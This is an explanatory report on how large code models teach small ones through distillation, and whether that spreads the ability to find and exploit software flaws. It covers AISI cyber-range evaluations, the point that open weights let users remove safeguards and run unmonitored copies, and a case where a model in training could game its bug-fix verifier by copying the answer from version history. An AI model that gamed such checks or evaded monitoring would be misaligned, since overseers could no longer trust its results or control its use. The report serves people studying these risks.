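# Can small code models taught by larger ones match them, and does that spread the ability to attack software?

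## What is a small code model, and why would its skill matter for security?

A code model is a language model that writes, completes, explains or repairs computer programs. Some specialise in code, and others are general chatbots that also program well. Small code models run on a single desktop computer or a good laptop, and developers often train them on programs and worked solutions written by a much larger model. This practice, called distillation, can make programming help cheap and private. It might do the same for attacking software, because finding and exploiting a weakness in a program are partly programming tasks.

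A code model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol such as a bracket. It gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the program is complete. In *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) write the probability of a program y given a plain-language description x as P_θ(y | x), where θ stands for the numbers inside the model. This is the product of the probabilities of the program's tokens, each of which depends on the description and the tokens before it. The model learns these probabilities in training, largely from huge collections of existing code. Many current models also work as agents, which means that a surrounding program lets them open files, run commands and read the resulting error messages, so they can try another repair when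 one fails.

### Why size sets memory and cost

The numbers inside the model are its parameters, or weights, and the model's size is usually measured by how many it has. A computer normally has to hold all of them in memory to run the model at a useful speed, so the memory needed is roughly the number of parameters times the space each one takes.

Take Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run them and modify them. Its makers at Qwen give it 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, a common format for publishing models, they fill 54 gigabytes (GB), far more than a 24 GB consumer graphics card can hold. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each parameter more coarsely, for example in 4 bits:

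27 billion × 4 bits = 108 billion bits = 13.5 billion bytes = 13.5 GB

That leaves about 10 GB of the card for working memory, which holds the model's internal record of the text and code it is processing. Real files are larger than this calculation suggests, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and often keep some layers at higher precision. Meswani (2026), in *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local*, puts the 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B at about 18 GB. It still fits on the 24 GB card with a context of up to 64,000 tokens, but the model's full context of 262,000 tokens needs a card with 32 GB or more. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, ran the preceding model of the same size from a 16.8 GB file, compared with 55.6 GB for the full version. Storing parameters at lower precision can reduce accuracy, so a benchmark score for the full model may not hold for the 4-bit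 copy.

Running a model takes computation as well as memory. The amount of computation depends on the model's active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, so it uses all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its layers into many parallel parts, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. A typical layer in Inkling, a large open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, sends each token through six of 256 experts, plus two more that are always on. According to the AI researcher Raschka, 41 billion of Inkling's 975 billion parameters are active for each token.

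A model's total size determines whether it fits in memory, while the number of active parameters determines much of its speed and running cost. In a laptop test by the software company Quesma, at 8 bits per parameter, a dense Qwen model with 27 billion parameters took 28 GB of memory and produced 17 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, took 37 GB but produced 85 tokens a second.

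The active parameter count can also understate how much work a model does per token. Inkling 2 Mini, a coding model that Thinking Machines released in November 2026, has 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active, and needs about 20 GB. But it runs each token through the middle half of its layers three times, so it does about as much work per token as a model with 5.4 billion active parameters (Cornelißen, 2026, *Inkling 2 Mini*).

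There is no official cutoff between small and large models. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) sets it at 30 billion parameters, because with quantization, models below that size can run on low-cost hardware. In this report, a "small model" has up to about 40 billion parameters and runs on one consumer graphics card or workstation. The slightly higher limit is meant to include the faster of the two models on Quesma's laptop.

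### Teachers, students and scores

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) trains on the output of a larger one (the teacher). The output may be finished programs, the reasoning that led to them, or the record of a whole working session. Some methods also need the teacher's probabilities for each token, but text alone is often enough, so the teacher can be a closed model, whose owner keeps its parameters private.

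AI companies commonly train models on other models' output. Thinking Machines used data from existing open models in the final phase of training Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). One of them was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, hardly more than Inkling, so the technique does not require a teacher much larger than the student. It matters most for access when the teacher is much larger and the student can run on a desktop computer.

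Researchers measure how much a student has learned by giving it programming tasks and running a verifier, a program that checks whether each answer works. The most common score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on its first attempt. Jiang and colleagues report that pass@1 on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises, rose from 3.6% for an early Google model with 8 billion parameters to 95.1% for a later system, LDB. Some tests use pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

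Repeated attempts can greatly raise a model's chance of solving a task. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 49% in three attempts (1 − 0.8³) and about 89% in ten. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is usually smaller. Still, pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, is a better measure for a programmer who wants a working answer now than for an attacker, who may need only one success and can wait for it.

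A useful way to compare a student with its teacher is the share of the gap recovered, which is the student's gain from training divided by the teacher's lead before training. If the student scored 20% before training and 50% after it, and the teacher scores 60%, the student has recovered 30 of 40 points, or 75%. The figure is unreliable when the teacher's initial lead was small, because a point or two of luck can then change it a lot. It is also affected by every weakness of the test used, and a student can recover the whole gap on easy exercises but very little of it on a large software project.

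### From a flaw to an intrusion

Jiang and colleagues list detecting vulnerabilities among the normal uses of code models, alongside completing, translating, repairing and testing code. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner never intended. Programming and security therefore overlap, but it is less clear how much, because an attack involves several kinds of work, which generally get harder as the attack goes on.

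Imagine an image viewer that believes whatever a picture file states about its own size. Four tasks lead from that mistake to serious damage:

1. Spotting the flaw. Someone reads the viewer's code and notices that it never checks the stated size.
2. Writing a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. Here it is a malformed picture that makes the viewer crash.
3. Building an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to achieve an attacker's aim, such as running commands on the victim's computer. This usually takes much more work than a crash, partly because modern systems have protections against it.
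4. Carrying out a multi-step intrusion. From the first computer the attacker looks for passwords, moves to other machines on the network and eventually reaches the data or the system that was the target.

Defenders also do the first three. The viewer's maintainers want to find the flaw before anyone else does. With a proof of concept, they can confirm that a reported flaw is real and later check that their repair works. They can use a working exploit to judge how urgent the repair is. A model good at these tasks therefore helps both attackers and defenders, and its output doesn't necessarily show which side is using it. Intrusion has a narrower legitimate use, in tests that a network's owner has ordered.

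Because the tasks differ so much, a score on one is weak evidence about the others. ExploitBench, a test that appears in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives the model a vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit. A high score shows skill at the third task but doesn't show whether the model would have found the vulnerability unaided.

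Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests single skills and whole attacks separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 narrow tasks covering skills such as finding vulnerabilities and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). They range from problems for a technically minded novice to ones for an expert with more than ten years' experience. For whole attacks, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attacks that need many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

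When a model stalls partway through such a range, AISI cannot always tell whether it lacks the security skill for the next step or is unable to keep a long plan going. The difference matters for small models because a student could learn individual techniques from its teacher and still lose track of the plan over 32 steps. The ranges are also easier than a well-defended network in that they have no active defenders.

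### Three barriers to access

Whether a skilled model adds to the danger depends on who can use it. Hardware, price and permission can each limit who has access. A small model needs no special hardware, a cheap one lowers the price of each task, and an open-weight one can be used without anyone's permission.

The provider of a closed model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up these options, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. Publishing the weights also has benefits, including private hosting, adaptation to special tasks and safety research that requires access to the weights.

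An open model can still be far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1,400 GB, enough to fill nearly sixty 24 GB graphics cards. For its predecessor Kimi K3, which is the same size, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight top-end data-centre processors from Nvidia or AMD as the easiest setup. The Qwen3.8 models that Qwen offers as open include one with 2.4 trillion parameters and one with 27 billion. Anyone may download either, but only the smaller one will run on an ordinary desktop.

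Few people own data-centre hardware, but many can rent it, so the barrier becomes the price, which need not be high. The cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 older Nvidia processors at $64 an hour, and the model was ready for use eleven minutes after the software started. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in AISI's tests on simulated corporate networks. The model refused none of the tasks.

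A low price per task does not require a small model either. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, has 744 billion parameters by Raschka's count. AISI compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, on security tasks that both solved every time, and put the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices and did not run GLM-5.2 through its developer's own service, so the real cost may differ. Closed models are getting cheaper too. Puri notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 costs about one-fifteenth as much to use as GPT-4 did in early 2023, for comparable results on many benchmarks.

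Attackers can already rent a large open model for the price of a dinner, so the main advantage of a small one is independence. A cloud company has payment details, can notice suspicious use and can close an account. Once downloaded, a small model can run on a graphics card at home with no outside company involved and no internet connection. After the card is bought, each further attempt costs little more than electricity. For an attacker who plans thousands of attempts, these advantages could matter more than a small difference in skill.

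### Two questions in one

Small models have improved quickly enough to be seriously compared with large ones. Puri collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given average score on six general tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Alibaba Cloud reports that its Qwen3.6 model with 27 billion parameters beat an earlier model of its own with 397 billion, by 77.2% to 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software projects. The margin is small, and the figures are the company's own. The result also does not show that distillation was responsible, since the newer model's design and the rest of its training may have improved as well.

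The first question is whether a small code model that learns from a larger one can match it at programming. The second is whether this kind of training spreads the ability to attack software. A yes to the first would not settle the second, because most programming tests measure whether a model can make software work, while an exploit depends on making it fail in one particular way, and an intrusion on doing many different things in the right order. The small model might match the larger one on programming tests and still be far worse at attacks. Even if it did learn to attack, it would add little to the spread if the same people could already get that ability from a large open model, and open models have been only months behind the best closed ones.

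Even if small code models can't match the larger models that teach them, they may still spread the ability to attack software. Much of the world's software is old and poorly maintained, and a model much weaker than its teacher may be good enough to find flaws in it.

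## How does a larger model teach a smaller one to write code?

In the simplest method, developers give the larger model thousands of programming tasks, keep the solutions that work, and train the smaller model to reproduce them token by token. Programming suits this method unusually well because a computer can check many of the solutions without a human reading them.

### From task to training example

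Suppose one task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. It becomes training material in five steps:

1. Choose the tasks. Developers collect problems from programming contests, faults reported in real projects, or exercises that a model has made up. They remove duplicates and anything that also appears in the tests they will later use to measure the student.
2. Sample the teacher's answers. The teacher attempts each task several times. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
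3. Run the answers. A verifier executes each function on lists whose largest number is known. One list contains only negative numbers, which catches functions that wrongly start counting from zero.
4. Keep what passes. Researchers call this rejection sampling.
5. Train the student. It receives the task and the beginning of a good answer and predicts the next token. The training program then adjusts the student's parameters so that the teacher's actual next token becomes more probable.

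The last step is called supervised fine-tuning. It trains the smaller model to predict the next token, the same way a model first learns from human code, but uses different text.

To train its own models, NVIDIA took problems from contest sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder and had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, solve them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 1.2 million worked solutions in Python, 1.0 million in C++ and another 1.3 million in Python that include the use of tools. For programs that run on graphics processors, NVIDIA used a verifier that rejected every candidate that failed to compile or gave wrong numbers, then kept the fastest of the rest.

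Tests catch only the mistakes they are written to detect, and an answer that passes can still be a bad training example. NVIDIA therefore also flagged sessions in which the teacher edited code without ever running the tests, issued many malformed commands or left debugging statements in the finished program.

Filtering also shifts the mix of tasks toward easy ones. If half of the tasks are easy and the teacher solves them 90% of the time, but it solves the hard half only 10% of the time, nine out of ten surviving answers come from easy tasks. The student then sees few examples of the hard tasks, which it most needs to learn. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) tests giving the teacher information that an ordinary attempt lacks, so that it can produce usable sessions for faults it would otherwise fail to repair. Adding those sessions raised the student's pass@1 by 8 percentage points. Using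 the same amount of computation for four times as many ordinary attempts did not match that result.

Some developers skip the tests. In *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), a teacher changed an existing project and wrote a description of the change. In a second session, the teacher tried to reproduce the change from the description alone. The second session's score is the share of changed lines from the first session that reappear in it. In training sets of up to 7,400 sessions, a 32-billion-parameter student learned about as much from sessions that scored 0 as from sessions that scored 1.

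That is weaker evidence against testing than it looks, since a score of 1 only means that two sessions agree, and no test had checked the first one. But Shen and colleagues also compared their data with two earlier datasets whose sessions had passed real tests. With the same teachers, students trained on their data did better than students trained on one of these datasets and about as well as students trained on the other. Their explanation is that a student first learns to find its way around a project and turn an intention into an edit, which a failed repair can also teach. They warn that correct code may matter more once the student has these skills, but they could not test this at their scale.

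### What the teacher can supply

Early distilled code models learned mostly from short texts. In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, partly on programming textbooks and exercises that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written. A textbook can introduce one idea at a time, with the explanation that public code often lacks.

Other developers in 2023 trained models on pairs of instructions and answers. Code Alpaca contained about 20,000 pairs, which an OpenAI model had generated from a small set of examples. Many of the tasks in such collections were simple and similar, and two later methods addressed this. Evol-Instruct has a model rewrite an easy task into a harder one, for example by adding a constraint. OSS-Instruct shows a model a random piece of open-source code and has it invent a task inspired by that code.

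An answer alone doesn't show the steps that led to it. Reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer, show some of them. In a trace for the list function, the model might propose a method, try it on a list of negative numbers, notice the mistake and correct it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained small Qwen and Llama models by plain fine-tuning on traces from its large R1 model, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

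Developers still know little about what makes a good trace. For its Nemotron 3.5 models, NVIDIA discarded traces shorter than 5,000 tokens to concentrate on problems that need many steps. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also reports that Super, the larger of the two models, kept improving over several passes through traces from Kimi K3, whereas an earlier NVIDIA model gained little after the first pass through traces from DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA suspects that Kimi K3's reasoning is more concise and takes longer to absorb, but the two students were different models, so the difference may not be due only to the teacher.

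To learn to work on whole projects, the student needs trajectories, which are full records of an agent's sessions. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the teachers worked on faults from real and synthetic datasets, and each fault came with the software needed to run its project. The teachers could read and change files, write and run tests, and revise their repairs. The researchers collected 3 to 12 attempts per fault, which showed them how hard each one was to repair.

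Such records are now plentiful. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) provides more than 200,000 of them in nine programming languages, produced by two open-weight teachers. The records have also grown longer. Most earlier collections stayed within 32,000 tokens per session. In *MindForge* (2026), the teacher builds a complete program from a specification without seeing the original source code, and its sessions average about 182 turns and run to as many as 272,000 tokens.

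Much of a trajectory is text that the teacher did not write, such as file contents and error messages. Developers usually leave this text out of the score, so that the student reads it but does not learn to imitate it. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) uses a collection of 35,140 successful sessions, the shortest for each task. The agent wrote only 0.31 billion of the collection's 1.29 billion tokens.

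### Text or probabilities

Training needs a number that says how far the student is from the teacher, which researchers call the loss. When the student learns from text, the loss for a teacher's answer y to a task x is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log P_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

Here P_θ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's token yₜ, given the task and all the earlier tokens. Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% to the three tokens of an answer. Using natural logarithms, these tokens add 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30 to the loss, so the token with the lowest probability accounts for most of the loss and most of the correction.

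The student can instead learn from the teacher's probabilities. At each position, the teacher has a probability T(v) for every token v in its vocabulary, and the student has its own S(v). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far apart they are:

D(T ‖ S) = Σᵥ T(v) log [T(v) / S(v)]

The divergence is zero if the two models give every token the same probability and positive otherwise. The loss for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at all its positions.

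Both losses pull the student in the same direction. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that minimising this divergence is equivalent to ordinary training on text sampled from the teacher. The losses differ in how much the student learns from each position. If the teacher would continue a program with `for` 60% of the time, each sampled text shows the student only one choice, so it takes many samples to reveal the 60%, while the teacher's probabilities show that figure and the alternatives at once.

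The first loss needs only text, which a closed model can supply. But the most useful text is the full reasoning trace, which providers of closed models often hide, as Shen and colleagues point out. The second loss needs the teacher's probabilities, so in practice the developer must own the teacher or have downloaded its parameters. In its standard form, this loss also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

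The probabilities take up a lot of space. In *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL*, Patiño, Rasul and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 1,000-token text produces about 150 million of them for a Qwen model, because the model's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens. Most are close to zero, so developers usually keep only the largest few at each position.

### Forward and reverse divergence

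The formula above is the forward KL divergence, which weights each token by the teacher's probability. Swapping the two models gives the reverse KL divergence, D(S ‖ T), which weights each token by the student's probability. A student that copies the teacher perfectly scores zero on both, but a small student often can't, and then the choice of divergence affects which mistakes it makes.

At a point in a program where a loop should begin, the teacher might give `for` a probability of 60%, `while` 39% and `return` 1%. Either `for` or `while` would work, but `return` would end the function too early. The table compares two imperfect students.

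| Model | `for` | `while` | `return` | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Teacher | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out student | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Concentrated student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.13 | 0.44 |

The forward divergence of the spread-out student is

0.60 × ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.39 × ln(0.39/0.30) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.30) = 0.31

and the reverse divergence of the concentrated student is

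0.98 × ln(0.98/0.60) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.39) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.01) = 0.44

Forward KL gives the spread-out student a lower loss than the concentrated one. It heavily penalises the concentrated student for rarely writing `while`, which the teacher would often write, but barely penalises the spread-out student for writing a faulty `return` 30% of the time. Reverse KL does penalise the faulty `return`, so it gives the concentrated student the lower loss, even though that student almost never writes one of the two good solutions.

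Reverse KL therefore suits a programmer who wants one answer that works. However, according to *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026), the student may settle on too few of the teacher's options, especially where the teacher is uncertain. This could matter to anyone who has the student attempt the same task many times, since repeating the same approach gains little.

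### The student writes and the teacher scores

A student model trained only on its teacher's answers rarely encounters its own mistakes during training. If it makes a mistake early in a program, it must continue from a point that the teacher would never have reached, and further errors become more likely. The problem grows with the length of the text, so it is serious for an agent that works through a hundred or more turns.

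On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write. The student attempts a task, and the teacher reads the attempt and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. The score for a token is

log T(token) − log S(token)

In the example above, the spread-out student would score +0.41 for writing `for`, +0.26 for `while` and −3.40 for `return`. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The average score, weighted by how often this student writes each token, is −0.78, which is the negative of the reverse KL divergence in the table. Raising the average score therefore lowers the divergence, without the need to calculate it over the whole vocabulary.

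Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* shows such scores for a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The much larger teacher gave the worst scores to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

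The teacher only has to read the attempt, which takes much less time than writing one of the same length. But it must return probabilities for the student's text, and a service that supplies only finished answers can't do that. The method also works poorly on anything entirely new to the student, because the teacher can't reward a correct token that the student never writes. Developers therefore usually train the student on the teacher's text first, and switch to the student's own attempts once those are reasonable.

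Scoring only the token the student wrote takes little computation, but the results are noisy. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable, so for V4 it compared the student's probabilities with its teachers' across the full vocabulary. To avoid storing all those probabilities, it saved the teachers' final internal values and recomputed the probabilities when needed. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) instead compares student and teacher on only the 16 tokens to which the student gives the highest probability.

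### Learning from tests without a teacher

Reinforcement learning with a verifier also starts from the student's own attempts, but a program judges them rather than a teacher doing so. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 this way on 2,847 problems from past programming olympiads. The model attempted each problem 16 times. A computer compiled and ran each solution, which earned 1 point if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. This training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

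A teacher gives feedback on every token, while a verifier that runs tests gives one score for the whole attempt, which doesn't show which line was wrong. However, Shen and colleagues found that although students could slightly exceed their teachers, the teacher's ability largely sets the limit. A student that learns from tests doesn't depend on a teacher's ability, and can keep improving as long as it sometimes solves a task that it usually fails.

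Reinforcement learning often follows distillation because a student model learns almost nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If the student solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 independent attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success. If distillation first raises the success rate to 20%, that chance is about 97%.

Verifiers can also reward the wrong thing. When NVIDIA trained a model to fix bugs in real projects, a project's version history sometimes still contained the correct fix, which the model could have copied. NVIDIA deleted the later versions and blocked the commands that could have fetched them from the internet.

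### How developers combined the methods in 2026

Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for home computers, went through nearly all of these stages. Its teacher was Muse Spark, Meta's much larger closed model. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the student spent the first 95% of its basic training matching the teacher's 256 most probable tokens at each position. For the last 5%, it learned from the actual text to correct for the rarer tokens that the top 256 leave out.

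Meta then trained it on worked solutions and long agent sessions, including successful sessions from Muse Spark's reinforcement learning. Meta followed this with on-policy distillation and then reinforcement learning. It reports that reinforcement learning consistently produced better results after on-policy distillation than directly after training on the teacher's text.

NVIDIA used a shorter sequence of training stages for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The student started as an earlier NVIDIA model of the same size that had already been through basic training. It then processed another trillion tokens of text while learning to match the probabilities that a 120-billion-parameter teacher gave its 128 most likely next tokens. The loss gave 90% of the weight to the forward KL divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities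 and 10% to predicting the actual next token, so that the student would also learn rare tokens. NVIDIA then trained the student on solutions written by teacher models and with reinforcement learning.

In both cases, a large model taught a small one, but many other developers now use distillation to combine several specialist models into one. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten expert models in subjects such as mathematics and programming, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single student model then wrote answers in all these subjects, and the relevant expert scored them. NVIDIA did much the same for its larger models, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a similar final stage. In this approach, reinforcement learning comes before distillation because it produces the teachers.

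These experts are usually the same size as the student. Hugging Face says that they make good teachers because they are specialised, and that some developers let a model teach itself. The company Cursor, for example, adds a hint to its model's instructions, then trains the same model to respond as it did with the hint, even when the hint is removed.

Training can continue after distillation. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) gave the finished 120-billion-parameter model further reinforcement learning on tasks that experts had written. The model improved again, including at repairing real software, without a new teacher.

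### What the teaching costs

Running the teacher and training the student are both cheap for programming sessions of ordinary length, and which costs more depends on the teacher's price. Shen and colleagues break down the cost of one session for a student with 32 billion parameters, assuming $2 an hour for a data-centre processor and early-2026 prices for the teachers.

| Teacher and how it ran | Teacher sampling | Student training | Training's share |
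|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.5-Air, developer's online service | $0.036 | $0.056 | 61% |
| GLM-4.6, developer's online service | $0.114 | $0.056 | 33% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, rented processors | $0.131 | $0.056 | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's online service | $0.467 | $0.056 | 11% |

The Claude figure comes from an earlier method and includes about five cents for inventing the task. A session takes about 35 requests, and each one sends the whole conversation so far, so the teacher rereads roughly 749,000 tokens in total and writes only 7,700 new ones. Providers charge much less for text they have just processed, but with Claude this repeated text still accounted for more than half the cost of running the session.

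At the prices in the first row, 16,000 sessions cost about $570 to produce and $900 to learn from. Using a published collection saves the $570. A company that owns the teacher can also save most of the cost of running it. Meta, for example, recorded Muse Spark's probabilities during its training, so it did not need a separate run to obtain them.

On-policy distillation also reduces the computation needed, because the small model learns more from each attempt. In an experiment with mathematics, Thinking Machines Lab estimated that the method took between a ninth and a thirtieth of the computation that further training on teacher text would have needed to reach the same score. The estimate of a ninth assumes that the teacher's text already exists. Both figures rest on extrapolation, because nobody ran the longer training. The Qwen team did measure a similar saving over reinforcement learning.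 On its own small model, distillation took 1,800 hours of processor time instead of 17,920 and gave a better result.

Reinforcement learning is the expensive method for programming too. Shen and colleagues spent 960 processor-hours, or about $1,900, teaching their student from text, including the teacher's work. The DeepSWE project started from the same untrained student and spent 9,180 hours, or about $18,400, on reinforcement learning to reach a similar level. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments. The first also leaves out the cost of creating the teacher, and distillation is cheap partly because someone else has already paid that cost.

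## Do the students match larger models at programming?

On short exercises, small student models have matched the models that taught them. On repairs to real software, good students from 2026 still have success rates about 4 to 11 percentage points below their teachers', though they beat much larger models from a year or more earlier. The newest small models come close to some large closed ones, but their makers don't always say whether a larger teacher was responsible.

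### Short functions

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python exercises that OpenAI published in 2021. Each one gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and a test program checks the model's code by running it on a few inputs.

Two students did well on this test in 2023. Microsoft's phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, solved 50.6% of the exercises. It was trained on about 1 billion tokens written by GPT-3.5 and several billion tokens of human code that Microsoft had selected for its teaching value. OpenAI had measured GPT-3.5 at 48.1%, so phi-1 matched its teacher on this test. WizardCoder, with 15 billion parameters, scored 57.3%, up from about 34% for StarCoder, the model it started from. It was trained on about 78,000 tasks and answers from an OpenAI model, with Evol-Instruct used to make the tasks harder step by step. Both students scored below GPT-4, which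 solved 67%.

Much of phi-1's HumanEval score came from the short last step of its training, which used fewer than 200 million tokens of exercises in much the same format as HumanEval's. Before that step, it solved 29% of the benchmark's problems. It may therefore be better at this kind of exercise than at programming in general.

HumanEval no longer separates good models. The LDB system scored 95.1%, leaving only eight exercises unsolved, and copies of the exercises have been on the internet for years. Developers try to remove them from training data, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that DeepSeek's filter, which looks for matching strings of ten words, can't catch paraphrases, so scores on tests from before 2024 may be inflated. A student could also learn the exercises indirectly, if a teacher trained on them writes close variants as training material. Qwen did not include HumanEval in the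 scores it published for Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026.

### Contest problems

Programming contest problems need more thought, because the program must be fast enough as well as correct. LiveCodeBench collects these problems with their publication dates, so testers can choose ones that appeared after a model's training data ended.

DeepSeek tested the students of its reasoning model R1 on problems from August 2024 to January 2025. The students all learned from the same 800,000 samples of R1's output. The table also shows their ratings on the contest site Codeforces, which work like chess ratings.

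| Model | Parameters | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | Codeforces rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 65.9% | 2029 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 57.5% | 1633 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 57.2% | 1691 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 53.1% | 1481 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 39.6% | 1205 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 37.6% | 1189 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 16.9% | 954 |
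| Qwen with reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 40.2% | not given |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached 87% of its teacher's score with about a twentieth of the parameters. The share of the gap recovered must be lower than that. If the student scored b before training, the share is

(57.2 − b) / (65.9 − b)

The share is 87% if the starting score, b, is zero, and it falls as b rises. DeepSeek's results don't include b, but if it were 30%, for example, the share would be 76%.

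Size mattered much more among the smallest students than among the larger ones. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters added 15.5 points, and going from 14 to 32 billion added 4.1. The Llama student with 70 billion parameters did no better than the Qwen student with 32 billion, but the two also started from different models.

The last row of the table shows a small model trained without a teacher. DeepSeek gave Qwen2.5-32B more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems, and it scored 17 points lower than the student of the same size. DeepSeek concluded that distillation works better for small models, since reinforcement learning at this scale takes enormous computing power and may not reach the same level. This result comes from one training run with the methods of early 2025. DeepSeek did not train the students with reinforcement learning but expected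 that doing so would improve them substantially, and later developers found that it did.

The students compared well with large models of the previous year. On LiveCodeBench, a test built from programming contest problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student beat GPT-4o (32.9%) and came within about a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38.9%). The student had learned from R1 to write out long reasoning before answering, which neither of those models did. Such reasoning helps more in contests than in ordinary software work. R1 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 27 points on LiveCodeBench, but scored 49.2% to Claude's 50.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real projects.

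By August 2026, contest problems had become easy for small models too. Qwen reports 90.3% for Qwen3.8-27B on a later edition of LiveCodeBench, compared with 88.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### When the score measures text

A study from Duke University seems to show that even a tiny student keeps nearly all of its teacher's skill. Paredes La Torre, Flores and Rodriguez (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe a Qwen student with 0.5 billion parameters and a teacher with 3 billion. They report that the student kept 70–91% of the teacher's score in English, using a set of about 15,000 questions and answers, and up to 93.5% in code. (Their account of the English experiment is inconsistent, because the detailed description names an older and smaller pair of models.)

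The 93.5% compares Rouge-L scores, which measure how much of a reference text reappears in the model's answer in the same order. Calculating these scores doesn't require running the code, so the 93.5% doesn't show that the student can program.

Take the function that returns the largest number in a list, and suppose the reference answer is `return max(xs)`. Counting each word and symbol as one unit, the wrong answer `return min(xs)` shares four of its five units with the reference and scores 80%. The correct answer `return sorted(xs)[-1]` sorts the list and takes the last number. It has nine units, of which four match, so it scores only 57%:

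2 × 4 / (5 + 9) = 0.57

The study's examples show the same problem. For code, the student has a Rouge-L score of 33.1 and the teacher 32.7. When asked for a loop from 1 to 10, the student gives invalid Python and the teacher's answer breaks off mid-line. In Spanish, the student's score is 96% of the teacher's, but its sample answer names New York as the capital of the United Kingdom.

### Repairs to real projects

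An agent fixing a bug in a real project must find the relevant files, change them and leave everything else working. SWE-bench Verified tests this with 500 bugs that users reported in 12 Python projects. A fix counts if the tests that used to fail now pass and no other tests start failing.

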